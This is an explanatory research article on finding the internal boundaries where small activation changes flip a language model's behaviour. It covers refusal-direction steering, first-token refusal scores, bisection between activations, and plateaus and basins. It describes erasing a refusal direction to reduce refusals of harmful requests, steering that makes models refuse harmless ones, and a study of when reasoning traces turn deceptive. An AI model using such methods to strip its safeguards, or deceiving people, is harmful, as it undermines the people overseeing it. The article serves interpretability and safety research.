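# Locating the boundaries at which small internal changes flip a language model's behaviour

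## What a behavioural boundary is and how behaviour is scored

A language model is a program that continues text, and its internal numbers largely determine what it writes next. Sometimes a small change to those numbers turns an answer into a refusal, or an English reply into a Chinese one. A behavioural boundary is the surface that separates the internal states leading to one behaviour from those leading to the other. Researchers look for these boundaries because a model can pass every test while its internal state is close to one. Before they can find a boundary, they have to define the behaviour precisely enough to give it a numerical score, which is a good part of the difficulty.

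### From text to an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the output of a small feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of this process. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model that *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) examines in detail, has 24 layers, and each of its activations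 is a list of 896 numbers.

After the last layer the model converts the activation at the final position into one number for every token in its vocabulary (151,936 of them in Qwen2.5-0.5B). These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and $T$ is the temperature, which flattens the distribution as it rises. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so one prompt yields one reply. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

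A chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The logits at the last of these tokens determine the probabilities for the first token of the reply, which is why many studies of refusal examine the model's internal state at or near that position.

### Steering and the refusal direction

Steering means adding a chosen vector $v$ to activations while the model runs, leaving its weights alone:

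$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The vector $v$ is usually a difference in means, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. In a harmless example, Jones ran eight philosophical sentences ("Is there something it is like to be me?") and eight neutral ones ("The package weighs two kilograms.") through Qwen2.5-0.5B, recorded the activation after layer 12 at the last token of each, and subtracted the neutral average from the philosophical one. The difference had length 8.1, whereas a typical activation at that layer has length 189. Jones then scaled the vector to length 189, so a strength of 0.07 adds a vector 7% as long as a typical activation, and a strength of about 0.043 reproduces the original difference between the two averages.

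That last step is worth copying, because a steering strength means very little on its own. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered with vectors of length one and settled on a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. The two models' activations may differ greatly in size, so these strengths don't show that Gemma is forty times harder to steer.

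Arditi and colleagues applied the difference in means to refusal in 2024. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, computed the difference at every layer and at each formatting token after the instruction, and kept the single vector that performed best on separate validation prompts. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector caused refusals of harmless requests, and erasing its direction reduced refusals of harmful ones. Asked for three physical benefits of yoga, the unmodified Gemma 7B listed them. With the vector added, it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Refusal became the field's standard example of a behaviour that a change along one direction can flip, although researchers still dispute how many directions it involves.

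### Regimes, scores, boundaries and margins

A behavioural regime is a set of internal states from which the model behaves in one recognisable way, such as refusing or writing in Greek. A behaviour score $s(h)$ is a number computed from the output that the state $h$ leads to, positive for one behaviour and negative for the other. The boundary is the set of states where $s(h) = 0$, or, for a score built on probabilities, where both behaviours are equally likely. The margin of a state is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary:

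$$m(h) = \min\{\,\|\delta\| : s(h+\delta) = 0\,\}$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring length, usually the ordinary Euclidean one.

If the score were a linear function of the state, $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$, the margin would be $|s(h)|/\|w\|$. For example, if the score is 6 and $\|w\|$ is 0.5, the boundary is 12 units away. In Jones's model, that distance is about 6% of the size of a typical activation, but one and a half times the natural gap between philosophical and neutral sentences. The right comparison depends on the kind of disturbance one is worried about.

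Steering along a particular vector usually takes a longer push to reach the boundary than the shortest route does, and may never reach it. The length of the push that first flips a behaviour is therefore an upper limit on the margin, and in a space of 896 dimensions it can be much larger than the margin.

A boundary also depends on the layer and token position of $h$, on the prompt and everything else held constant, and on how the behaviour is scored. Two researchers may disagree about where "the refusal boundary" lies only because they scored refusal differently.

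### Prompt, activation, and the text so far

A researcher can try to change a model's behaviour by altering its prompt, its activations, or the text it has already written, and what counts as a small change is different for each.

Changing the words in a prompt alters the activations at the changed position and at every later one. Words are discrete, so these edits cannot be made arbitrarily small. A one-word edit can move an activation much further than a full paraphrase does.

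Activations, by contrast, are continuous, so a change to them can be arbitrarily small and has a well-defined length. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that steering Llama 3 8B Instruct at one token position was enough to make it refuse a benign request, whereas Arditi and colleagues had added their vector at every position. Finlayson and colleagues describe steering as moving an activation from one basin, a region whose states later layers draw together, into another, and they describe switching a model from English to Chinese in the same way. The drawback is that no real text may produce the altered activation, and a boundary there might not matter.

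Working from the text generated so far avoids that problem. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) cut off reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer, after a given sentence. They then had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how many continuations ended in deception. This changes nothing inside the model, and the model reached every state through its own generation. The method can show that the odds of deception shifted after, say, the twelfth sentence, but it cannot measure how far, in any norm, the state was from shifting earlier.

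### Crossing a boundary and losing a regime

So far the boundary has stayed put while the state moved. There is another way for behaviour to flip, in which a parameter of the system changes until one of the regimes no longer exists. Mathematicians call such a qualitative change a bifurcation, and a textbook equation shows how it differs from a crossing:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r + x^2$$

When the parameter $r$ is −0.04, the system has two resting points, $x = -0.2$ and $x = 0.2$. The lower one attracts and the upper one repels, so a state that starts below 0.2 settles at −0.2, and one that starts above 0.2 grows without limit. The boundary is therefore at 0.2, and the resting state at −0.2 has a margin of 0.4. An upward kick of 0.5 from that state crosses the boundary and changes the behaviour.

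If we instead leave $x$ alone and raise $r$ to −0.01, the two points move to −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin halves to 0.2. At $r = 0$ the points meet, and above zero neither exists, so the resting state disappears without any kick. This type of bifurcation is called a fold. The two ideas are connected because the margin shrinks to zero as $r$ approaches the fold, so smaller and smaller kicks are enough to push the system out of its resting state.

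Jones found folds in a real language model by varying temperature and steering strength. The prompt stayed fixed, and the model received, in place of its last word, a probability-weighted average of all the words it might have produced. Depending on the two parameters, this feedback loop either repeated a fixed string of text or behaved chaotically. A repeating pattern could vanish by merging with an unstable one, much as the two resting points do above. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long the loop would stay near the place where a repeating pattern had been, and 42 of 48 predictions came within one step of the measured time. Jones states that ordinary text generation, where the context grows with every token, is a different system. These folds are therefore not evidence that a chat model's refusals disappear in the same way.

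Adding a steering vector once, at one position, moves the model's state. Adding it at every position in a reply instead changes the system in which that state evolves, and the steering strength acts as a parameter of that system.

### Scoring a reply by its first token

The cheapest behaviour score comes from the first token of the reply. Models that refuse tend to open with a handful of stock phrases, so the logits at the end of the prompt already carry a forecast, and nobody has to generate any text. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, use this version, the first-token refusal margin:

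$$G = \ln\Big(\sum_{i \in R} e^{z_i}\Big) - \ln\Big(\sum_{j \in C} e^{z_j}\Big)$$

The set $R$ holds refusal openers: I, I'm, Sorry, Unfortunately, As, Cannot, No, Apolog (the first piece of "Apologies"). The set $C$ holds compliance openers: Sure, Here, Certainly, Okay, To, Yes, Of. At temperature 1, $G$ equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels in the subtraction. It is zero when the two groups are equally likely. Despite its name, $G$ is a score in logits, not a margin in the sense of a distance.

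Arditi and colleagues had used a slightly different score, the log-odds of the refusal openers against every other token in the vocabulary, which moves the boundary. Suppose refusal openers hold 30% of the probability, compliance openers 10%, and words on neither list the remaining 60%. Foo and Lee's score is $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.1$, which counts as a refusal, while Arditi and colleagues' score is $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, which does not.

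By Arditi's score, the same procedure can work unevenly across models. With the refusal vector added, harmless prompts averaged 6.85 on Gemma 7B, which is far past the boundary and means odds of roughly 900 to 1 in favour of a refusal opener. On Llama-3 70B they averaged 0.13, which is roughly at the boundary.

Foo and Lee tested how well the first token predicts the whole reply by comparing the sign of $G$ with labels from full-text judges on 180 outputs of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni. The sign and the labels agreed on 81% of outputs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed on 97% where $G$ was above 3 or below −3, meaning that one group of openers was at least twenty times as probable as the other. Agreement fell to 70% on the outputs that Foo and Lee had produced by altering activations, where $G$ was near zero, so the score is least reliable close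 to a boundary, which is where a search for one has to rely on it.

Part of the problem is that the word lists can misclassify answers. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSMIC* that "I can do that!" begins with a refusal opener and "Here's why I cannot help" begins with a compliance opener. This was less of a risk for Foo and Lee, since all 300 refusals they had stored from Qwen2.5-Omni began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I", but that is a pattern in one model's answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers on multiple-choice questions and found that the scores heavily misrepresented the text. It warned especially about sensitive topics where refusal is likely.

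A reply also has more than one token. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined factual questions that models got wrong and edited an internal state to bring out the right answer. The edit recovered the correct first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of the failures, but the full correct answer in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

Foo and Lee's comparison across models supports the same conclusion. Removing their refusal direction lowered $G$ by broadly similar amounts in four models, but the share of refusals that changed in the written text ranged from 75% in Qwen2.5-Omni to none in DeSTA2.5. Different starting values of $G$ probably explain some of this. Qwen2.5-Omni started at 6.85 and fell by 7.10, to just below zero, while DeSTA2.5 started at 8.18 and fell by 6.03, which left it above zero. But the same subtraction puts Voxtral further below zero than Qwen2.5-Omni, and only 49% of its refusals changed.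 As Foo and Lee note, the starting values and the shifts come from separate runs, so the subtraction is only suggestive.

### Scoring whole replies

The alternative is to sample replies from the model in each state and label them. A state's behaviour rate is the share of its replies that show the behaviour, and its score is that rate minus one half.

Rates are noisy. If the true rate is $p$ and the researcher draws $n$ replies, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, in other words at the boundary. Merrill and Srivastava work it out for their 50 continuations:

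$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.10$$

The left-hand figure is the error of one rate, and the right-hand figure is the error of the difference between two rates. Measured rates of 45% before a sentence and 55% after it are therefore no evidence that the sentence had an effect. Merrill and Srivastava count a jump only when it exceeds 0.3, about three standard errors. Estimating a rate near one half to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 400 replies per state.

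The researchers also compared smaller samples with a reference of 100 continuations. The average error was 0.103 with 10 samples, 0.058 with 25 and 0.033 with 50, and 50 samples located 94.4% of the large jumps to within one sentence. These figures make the smaller samples look slightly more accurate than they are, because the researchers drew them from the same 100 continuations. The 50 samples, for example, make up half of the reference they are compared with.

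A rate over many prompts differs from a rate over many replies to one prompt, though the two are easily confused. Arditi and colleagues apply the same error formula to 100 instructions with one greedy reply each. If half of those replies are refusals, every instruction might lie on the boundary, or half might lie far to one side of it and half far to the other. Joad and colleagues provide a clear case of the second possibility. They sorted prompts by whether the model should refuse and whether it did, then drew 50 from each of the four groups. This selection fixes the unaltered model's refusal rate on harmful prompts at 50%, and also its over-refusal rate (the share of benign prompts it refuses), so neither figure is evidence that any prompt is close to flipping.

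A person or a program still has to label the replies. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and they show where this method fails. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one of their models generated an explanation that the Earth is round. The reply contained no refusal phrase, though it did not do what the user wanted. Another reply opened with a refusal and then complied, but the search counted it as a refusal.

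Most recent work uses another language model to score behaviour, with decent results. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model judge matched human coders' final labels for 95 of 100 responses. Judges also disagree with one another, more on some questions than on others. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared three extra judges with its main ones. They agreed on 94.3% to 95.0% of labels for whether a reply to a benign query was a refusal, but on only 84.8% to 91.2% for whether a reply to a harmful query complied with it. Changing the judge barely affected overall rates, because individual disagreements largely cancelled out. That is less reassuring for a boundary search, which depends on the labels of particular borderline replies.

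For behaviours without a yes-or-no answer, a judge can grade each reply. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 mark each reply from 0 to 100 for the target trait and, in separate calls, for coherence and relevance. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when a prompt alone requested the behaviour, so the trait mark by itself would have given credit to a lot of incoherent text. A graded score also has no natural threshold, so researchers must choose the mark at which the behaviour begins, such as 50 or 70, and the location of the boundary depends on that choice.

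Merrill and Srivastava avoid the need for judges by building tasks whose rules determine the label. In their card game, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank, and the move is deceptive if and only if a card doesn't match. In another task, an adviser is deceptive if it recommends a product that pays the adviser most and is worst for the client. These labels are very clear, but they don't take motive into account. In the maze task, for example, a guide counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a step off the shortest path. The guide sees the correct directions and earns more from a longer route, so most such steps are probably self-serving, but a mistake would get the same label.

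### Contrasts that measure the wrong thing

Even a perfect score cannot make up for a badly chosen contrast. A difference in means captures everything that separates two sets of prompts on average, whether or not the researcher intended it. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones. Chat models refuse nearly all of the former and hardly any of the latter, so harmfulness and refusal vary together. They acknowledge that "refusal direction" is a functional label and that the vector might stand for "harm" or "danger".

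Suppose harmfulness adds a vector $a$ to the average activation, refusing adds a vector $b$, and the two effects sum. Subtracting the average for answered harmless requests from the average for refused harmful ones gives $a + b$, while subtracting it from the average for refused harmless requests gives $b$ alone. The four groups that Joad and colleagues assembled would allow the second comparison, but they searched for refusal features by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones, which leaves $a$ and $b$ mixed.

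There is good evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, extracted a direction for each. In their LessWrong summary of the same title, they report that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last token of the whole prompt cluster by whether the model will refuse. They then appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answers "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

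A reader on the forum reasonably objected that a true refusal in that test would be declining to answer the question, and "No" is an answer, so perhaps the refusal direction only makes refusal-like words more probable. The authors largely accepted the point and described the effect as shallow. The objection may also apply to first-token scores, since "No" is on Foo and Lee's list of refusal openers.

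A direction separating approving from disapproving moral judgements is a poor stand-in for the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the cosine between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and got 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as not knowing the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) built a separate direction for each kind of refusal. Adding either one generally made models refuse prompts they had otherwise accepted, strongly in Llama and more weakly in Gemma, so the fact that a direction induces refusals does not show which kind of refusal it represents.

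The contrast used to build a direction can partly reflect style. Foo and Lee paired naturally worded harmful requests with template-generated benign prompts on the same subjects. Removing the resulting direction at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered $G$ by 7.10. When they rebuilt the direction with naturally worded benign prompts, removing it lowered $G$ by only 1.79.

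## Finding the crossing between two internal states

Once a behaviour has a score, the most direct way to find its boundary is to take two activations that lead to different behaviours and search the path between them. The search needs only activation patching (overwriting an activation partway through a run and continuing the run from there), not derivatives.

### Interpolation and bisection

Suppose activation $A$ leads to an English reply, and activation $B$, from the same layer and token position, leads to a Chinese one. The points on the straight line between them are

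$$h(\alpha) = A + \alpha(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The researcher runs the first prompt, replaces $A$ with $h(\alpha)$, computes the remaining layers and records the score. A first-token score changes continuously with $\alpha$, because every operation in those layers is continuous. If the score is positive at one end of the path and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere in between.

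Bisection then narrows down where the crossing lies. The researcher tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have opposite signs, and repeats. Each step halves the interval, so ten steps shrink it to 1/1024 of the original path. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that pairs of early-layer activations in GPT-2 small lie about 40 units apart on average. Over that distance, ten steps would locate a crossing to within 0.04 units, while an evenly spaced grid would need over a thousand runs for the same precision.

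It helps to check the model's behaviour at $\alpha = 1$ before starting, because patching replaces the activation at only one position and later layers still use activations from the rest of the first prompt. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, replacing $A$ with $B$ reproduces the second prompt's output exactly. When the prompts are unrelated, $\alpha = 1$ puts $B$ at the end of a text that did not produce it, so the model may not behave as it did on the second prompt.

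Bisection is also sensitive to noise. If the score has the wrong sign at one step, the search continues in the wrong half and cannot recover. When the score is a rate estimated from sampled replies, the last few steps are mostly guesswork because the rate is then close to one half. A sensible compromise is to bisect on the logits, which are the same on every run, and then sample full replies from states slightly to either side of the crossing. Numerical precision also limits the search, because many models run in a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. By the tenth halving, rounding removes much of the difference between neighbouring points. Running the search in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this.

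### Why a coarse grid comes first

If the signs at the two ends of the path differ, the path crosses the boundary an odd number of times, but bisection finds only one crossing. The path can also cross twice when the signs match, with a stretch of the other behaviour in between. The usual precaution is to test evenly spaced points first, then bisect between neighbouring points whose signs differ.

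Researchers in other fields do the same. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, simulated the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards, which in their climate model can settle into a strong or a weak state. They mixed a strong state and a weak one in nine evenly spaced proportions and ran each mixture for 200 simulated years. The mixture with 10% of the weak state stayed strong and the other eight went weak, so the crossing was between 10% and 20%, far from the midpoint. *Rayleigh-Benard convection with phase changes in a Galerkin model* (2011) describes a similar search that began with 65 points.

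After that, Börner and colleagues kept testing nine points at a time because they could run the simulations in parallel, and each round cut the interval by a factor of ten. A language model can process nine patched activations in one batch, so three rounds would narrow the interval to a thousandth of its original width. That takes 27 runs, compared with ten for bisection, but only three batches have to run in sequence.

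A grid can miss any stretch of behaviour narrower than its spacing. With 50 points the spacing is about 2% of the path, and halving one such gap five times locates a crossing to better than one part in 1,500. Whether 2% is fine enough depends on how folded the boundary is, which nobody knows in advance. Schneider, Eckhardt and Yorke (2007), in *Turbulence Transition and the Edge of Chaos in Pipe Flow*, encountered this problem when they measured how strong a disturbance must be to make smooth flow in a pipe turn turbulent. As they raised the Reynolds number, which grows with the speed of the flow, from 3840 to 3875, the threshold dropped abruptly from 0.0398 to 0.0380. A finer scan showed that the boundary folds back on itself there, so a steadily growing disturbance can enter the turbulent region, leave it and enter again. If a crossing in a language model jumps after a trivial change to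 the prompt, a fold is one of the first things to suspect.

### Straight and circular paths

A straight path between two activations of equal length passes closer to the origin than either endpoint. If both have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\varphi$, the midpoint has length $r\cos(\varphi/2)$. When the activations are perpendicular, the midpoint is 29% shorter than the endpoints. The activations that Giglemiani and colleagues used had a typical length of 56. For two such activations that are 40 apart, the midpoint has length 52.3, which is only 7% shorter.

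The dip in length matters because most models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and feedforward step. A step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, so the rescaled vector changes fastest where the path comes nearest the origin. An abrupt change in the middle of a straight path could therefore be partly due to the shape of the path.

The alternative is to rotate the activation while holding its length fixed:

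$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the activation $x$ scaled to length one, and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to it. To aim the circle at a second activation, the researcher takes the difference between the two activations and removes the part along $x$. The path starts at $x$ when $\theta = 0$ and reaches $-x$ at 180°. A rotation by $\theta$ moves the activation a straight-line distance of $2\|x\|\sin(\theta/2)$, so a 40° rotation moves it by 68% of its length.

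Finlayson and colleagues switched to circles after they had problems with straight probes. Far out along a straight line, the activation becomes very long but the amount a layer adds to it stays bounded, so in many models the layer does little more than add a constant. A circle starting at one activation passes through the direction of the second, but it reaches the second activation itself only if the two have equal lengths. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) solve this by rotating the direction while gradually changing the length from that of the first activation to that of the second.

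For activations of similar length at a modest angle to each other, the choice between a straight path and a circular one probably makes little difference. A straight path is better suited to predicting what a steering vector will do, because steering moves activations in a straight line. For mapping the space around an activation, I expect circular paths to mislead less often. Where the two paths give different results, both results are worth having.

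### Plateaus and the jumps between them

Experiments of this kind found plateaus, regions where small changes to an activation barely alter the output, and these make crossings easier to locate. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Around activations from real text, the probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Random vectors had no plateau around them.

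The two researchers looked for plateaus because of a theory that models store more features than they have dimensions, and so need some way to suppress interference between the features. A commenter objected that the results would follow without the theory. Heimersheim conceded that the explanation need not be that theory, but still thought some kind of error correction was needed to explain the results. The report also says the plateaus may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on activations unlike those it normally produces.

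Giglemiani and colleagues measured where the plateau ends. Starting from 1,000 real activations, they moved towards other real ones in steps of half a unit and noted where the output changed fastest. On average that happened after 20.6 units, about halfway to the target.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the work to newer models. They interpolated along straight lines after the first layer, at the last token, and measured how far the result had moved by the end of the network:

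$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A))\|$$

$F$ stands for all the remaining layers, and the researchers computed $d$ at 50 values of $\alpha$. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". The model's top prediction is "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. Between these two prompts, $d$ stayed flat, jumped, and went flat again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", $d$ rose almost in a straight line, which the researchers took as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

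Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, the median curve was steeper in larger models, in tests of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. It also steepened during training, from nearly a straight line in models with random weights. Interpolating after the seventh layer instead of the first gave a gentler jump. A path between dissimilar prompts usually crossed one visible boundary, although hundreds or thousands of individual units switched sign along it.

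Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, the main model in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They measured the plateaus by the angle at which the output change passes a threshold.

A boundary is less arbitrary when the change is a sharp jump. If almost all the change happens between $\alpha = 0.45$ and $0.55$, a first-token score and a judge's mark will probably put the crossing in nearly the same place, whatever threshold the researcher picks. If the curve is a straight line, the location of the crossing depends on the threshold. But $d$ has no sign and measures any change in the output, including a switch from "quiet" to "a" that alters no behaviour of interest, so a jump in $d$ marks a crossing only if the behaviour score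 also changes sign there.

Shinkle and Heimersheim traced where the jumps arise in GPT-2 Large. They patched at one layer and recorded at each later one, and the plateaus grew flatter and the jump steeper with every layer in between. Freezing the output of the attention steps at its average along the path hardly changed the curves, but freezing the feedforward networks eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without the usual rescaling step gave almost identical curves, so the plateaus do not depend on that step, though the model was trained with it before it was removed.

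A toy calculation shows how small changes at each layer can combine into a steep jump. Let $t$ be the fraction of the way from one output to the other, and suppose each layer replaces $t$ with $3t^2 - 2t^3$. One layer moves 0.4 only to 0.352, but five layers move it to 0.028 and, by symmetry, move 0.6 to 0.972. Real layers all differ, but the calculation suggests why patching early in a network, where more layers follow, gives sharper crossings than patching late.

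### Basins and the bands between them

The plateau experiments measure effects at the end of the network, whereas Finlayson and colleagues studied how a few layers change the space itself. They sent every point of a circle through a block of layers and measured the speed of the resulting curve, or how far the output moves for a small turn of the input. A basin is a stretch of low speed, where the layers draw neighbouring states together relative to the rest of the circle. It is separated from the next basin by a band of high speed, where the layers pull neighbouring states apart.

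The researchers compared activations from real text with synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They made the synthetic ones in several ways, including shuffling each coordinate among real activations and drawing vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Speed did not distinguish real from synthetic activations when measured around a single activation and through a single layer, but it did when measured on circles through two activations and over several layers. Two real activations usually had a band of high speed between them, whereas two synthetic ones tended to lie in the same basin.

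To measure this, they tested how well the height of the band distinguished 128 fresh pairs of real activations from synthetic pairs. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher band than a randomly chosen synthetic one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.938 for Qwen against Gaussian activations to 0.996 for OLMo against shuffled ones.

A second test measured how much a layer lengthens an activation. Real activations usually grew a little, while synthetic ones often shrank. At each model's best layer, the test separated real activations from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, but performance varied greatly by layer. In Llama, the AUROC was 0.983 at layer 18 and 0.555 at layer 31. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the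 network corrects errors. In a boundary search, these tests are useful for checking whether a crossing lies among states that resemble the model's own.

Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction in the usual way, then mapped the stretching around each token of the model's replies, with the refusal direction on one axis and a random direction on the other. For the question "Why is the sky blue?", each token's activation lay in a basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When the model refused a harmful request, the activations lay on the refusal side, often with a shallow basin on the other side. They then asked the sky question again and moved only the first reply token's activation to the low point of the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens also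 fell on the refusal side.

This is a visual case study in one model, and it doesn't report a flip rate over a set of prompts. The position of the later activations is also weaker evidence of a basin than it looks, because once a reply has opened with a refusal, that text will tend to keep the model refusing even without a basin.

At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers steered English text towards Chinese using the difference between mean activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia text. Maps of the activation space showed separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with English taking up the largest area. On circles in the Chinese direction, activations in the first basin produced English tokens and those in the second produced Chinese tokens.

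If steering works by moving an activation into the next basin, a fixed strength should overshoot for some tokens and undershoot for others. The researchers therefore chose a strength for each token, up to a maximum, that moved its activation to the deepest low-speed point in the Chinese direction. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, they took the token to be Chinese already and left its activation unchanged. They compared this adaptive method with the raw difference between the averages, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations, and an oracle that picks the best strength for each token based on the result. The table gives the percentage of greedily chosen tokens on 10,000 test tokens from each source. The remainder are neutral, such as punctuation.

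| Steering strength | Wikipedia: non-Chinese | Wikipedia: Chinese | Web text: non-Chinese | Web text: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2 | 59.2 | 18.7 | 58.6 |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2 | 68.1 | 8.2 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 10.6 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 77.9 |
| Oracle | 4.4 | 79.1 | 3.9 | 82.4 |

The adaptive method beat the tuned strength on every measure, by small but statistically significant margins. The paper reports 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones on web text, which are changes of 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. Tuning a single fixed strength improved results much more than adapting it afterwards. For non-Chinese tokens, adapting closed 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on web text, but only 9% on Wikipedia. The position of a basin therefore helps indicate how hard to push a given token, but the best strength also depends heavily on other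 factors.

### Edge tracking in fluids

Fluid dynamicists have been bisecting between smooth (laminar) and turbulent flow for 25 years. Laminar flow in a pipe or channel can survive small disturbances but become turbulent after larger ones. *Emergence of chaos and fractality in the basin boundary* (2026) credits Itano and Toh with the first use of the technique in such a flow, in 2001. Skufca, Yorke and Eckhardt explain it especially clearly in *Edge of Chaos in a Parallel Shear Flow* (2006), using a model flow with nine variables.

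They began with one state near laminar flow and one that became turbulent. They classified each state in between by running it forward and checking whether the disturbance ever grew past a chosen size. Repeated bisection gave pairs of starting states about $10^{-7}$, then $10^{-10}$, then $10^{-13}$ apart. In each pair, one state became turbulent, while the disturbance in the other died away. The closer the pair, the longer both stayed near the boundary, which fluid dynamicists call the edge.

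Bisection alone cannot keep them there for long. If a gap of size $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$, it reaches size $\Delta$ after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Each halving of $\varepsilon$ adds only $(\ln 2)/\lambda$ to that time, and after about 53 halvings ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can no longer separate the two states. Skufca and colleagues therefore ran the pair forward, stopped before the gap grew large, and bisected again between the two new states. Repeating this extends the path along the edge to any length. The path settled into a repeating cycle at low Reynolds numbers and became chaotic above about 402.

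Such paths approach an edge state, which attracts states exactly on the edge and repels those on either side. Schneider and colleagues found one in a full simulation of pipe flow with about 120,000 variables by repeating the bisection roughly every 200 time units. This took more than 4,000 runs, and a turbulent run of 1,000 time units took one processor almost a day.

An edge state can have properties found in neither of the two behaviours it separates. In the Atlantic simulation of Börner and colleagues, the deep North Atlantic was less salty on the edge than in either the strong or the weak state. A language model's activations at a boundary may likewise have properties that averaging the two regimes would not reveal.

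### What carries over to a language model

Bisection works the same way in a language model as in fluid dynamics, with the remaining layers replacing the simulation. However, fluid dynamicists define the two sides of an edge by where a state ends up in the long run. A network of 32 layers applies 32 different steps and stops, so strictly speaking it has no long run and no edge state to settle on. The behaviour score therefore has to determine which side a state is on.

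Beneitez, Duguet and colleagues (2020), in *Edge manifold as a Lagrangian Coherent Structure in a high-dimensional state space*, object to the long-run definition even for fluids, because some turbulence eventually dies out and leaves laminar flow as the only final state. They also point out that bisection yields little more than a list of yes-or-no labels. They instead use finite-time Lyapunov exponents to measure how quickly neighbouring states separate over a fixed time. This approach suits a network much better.

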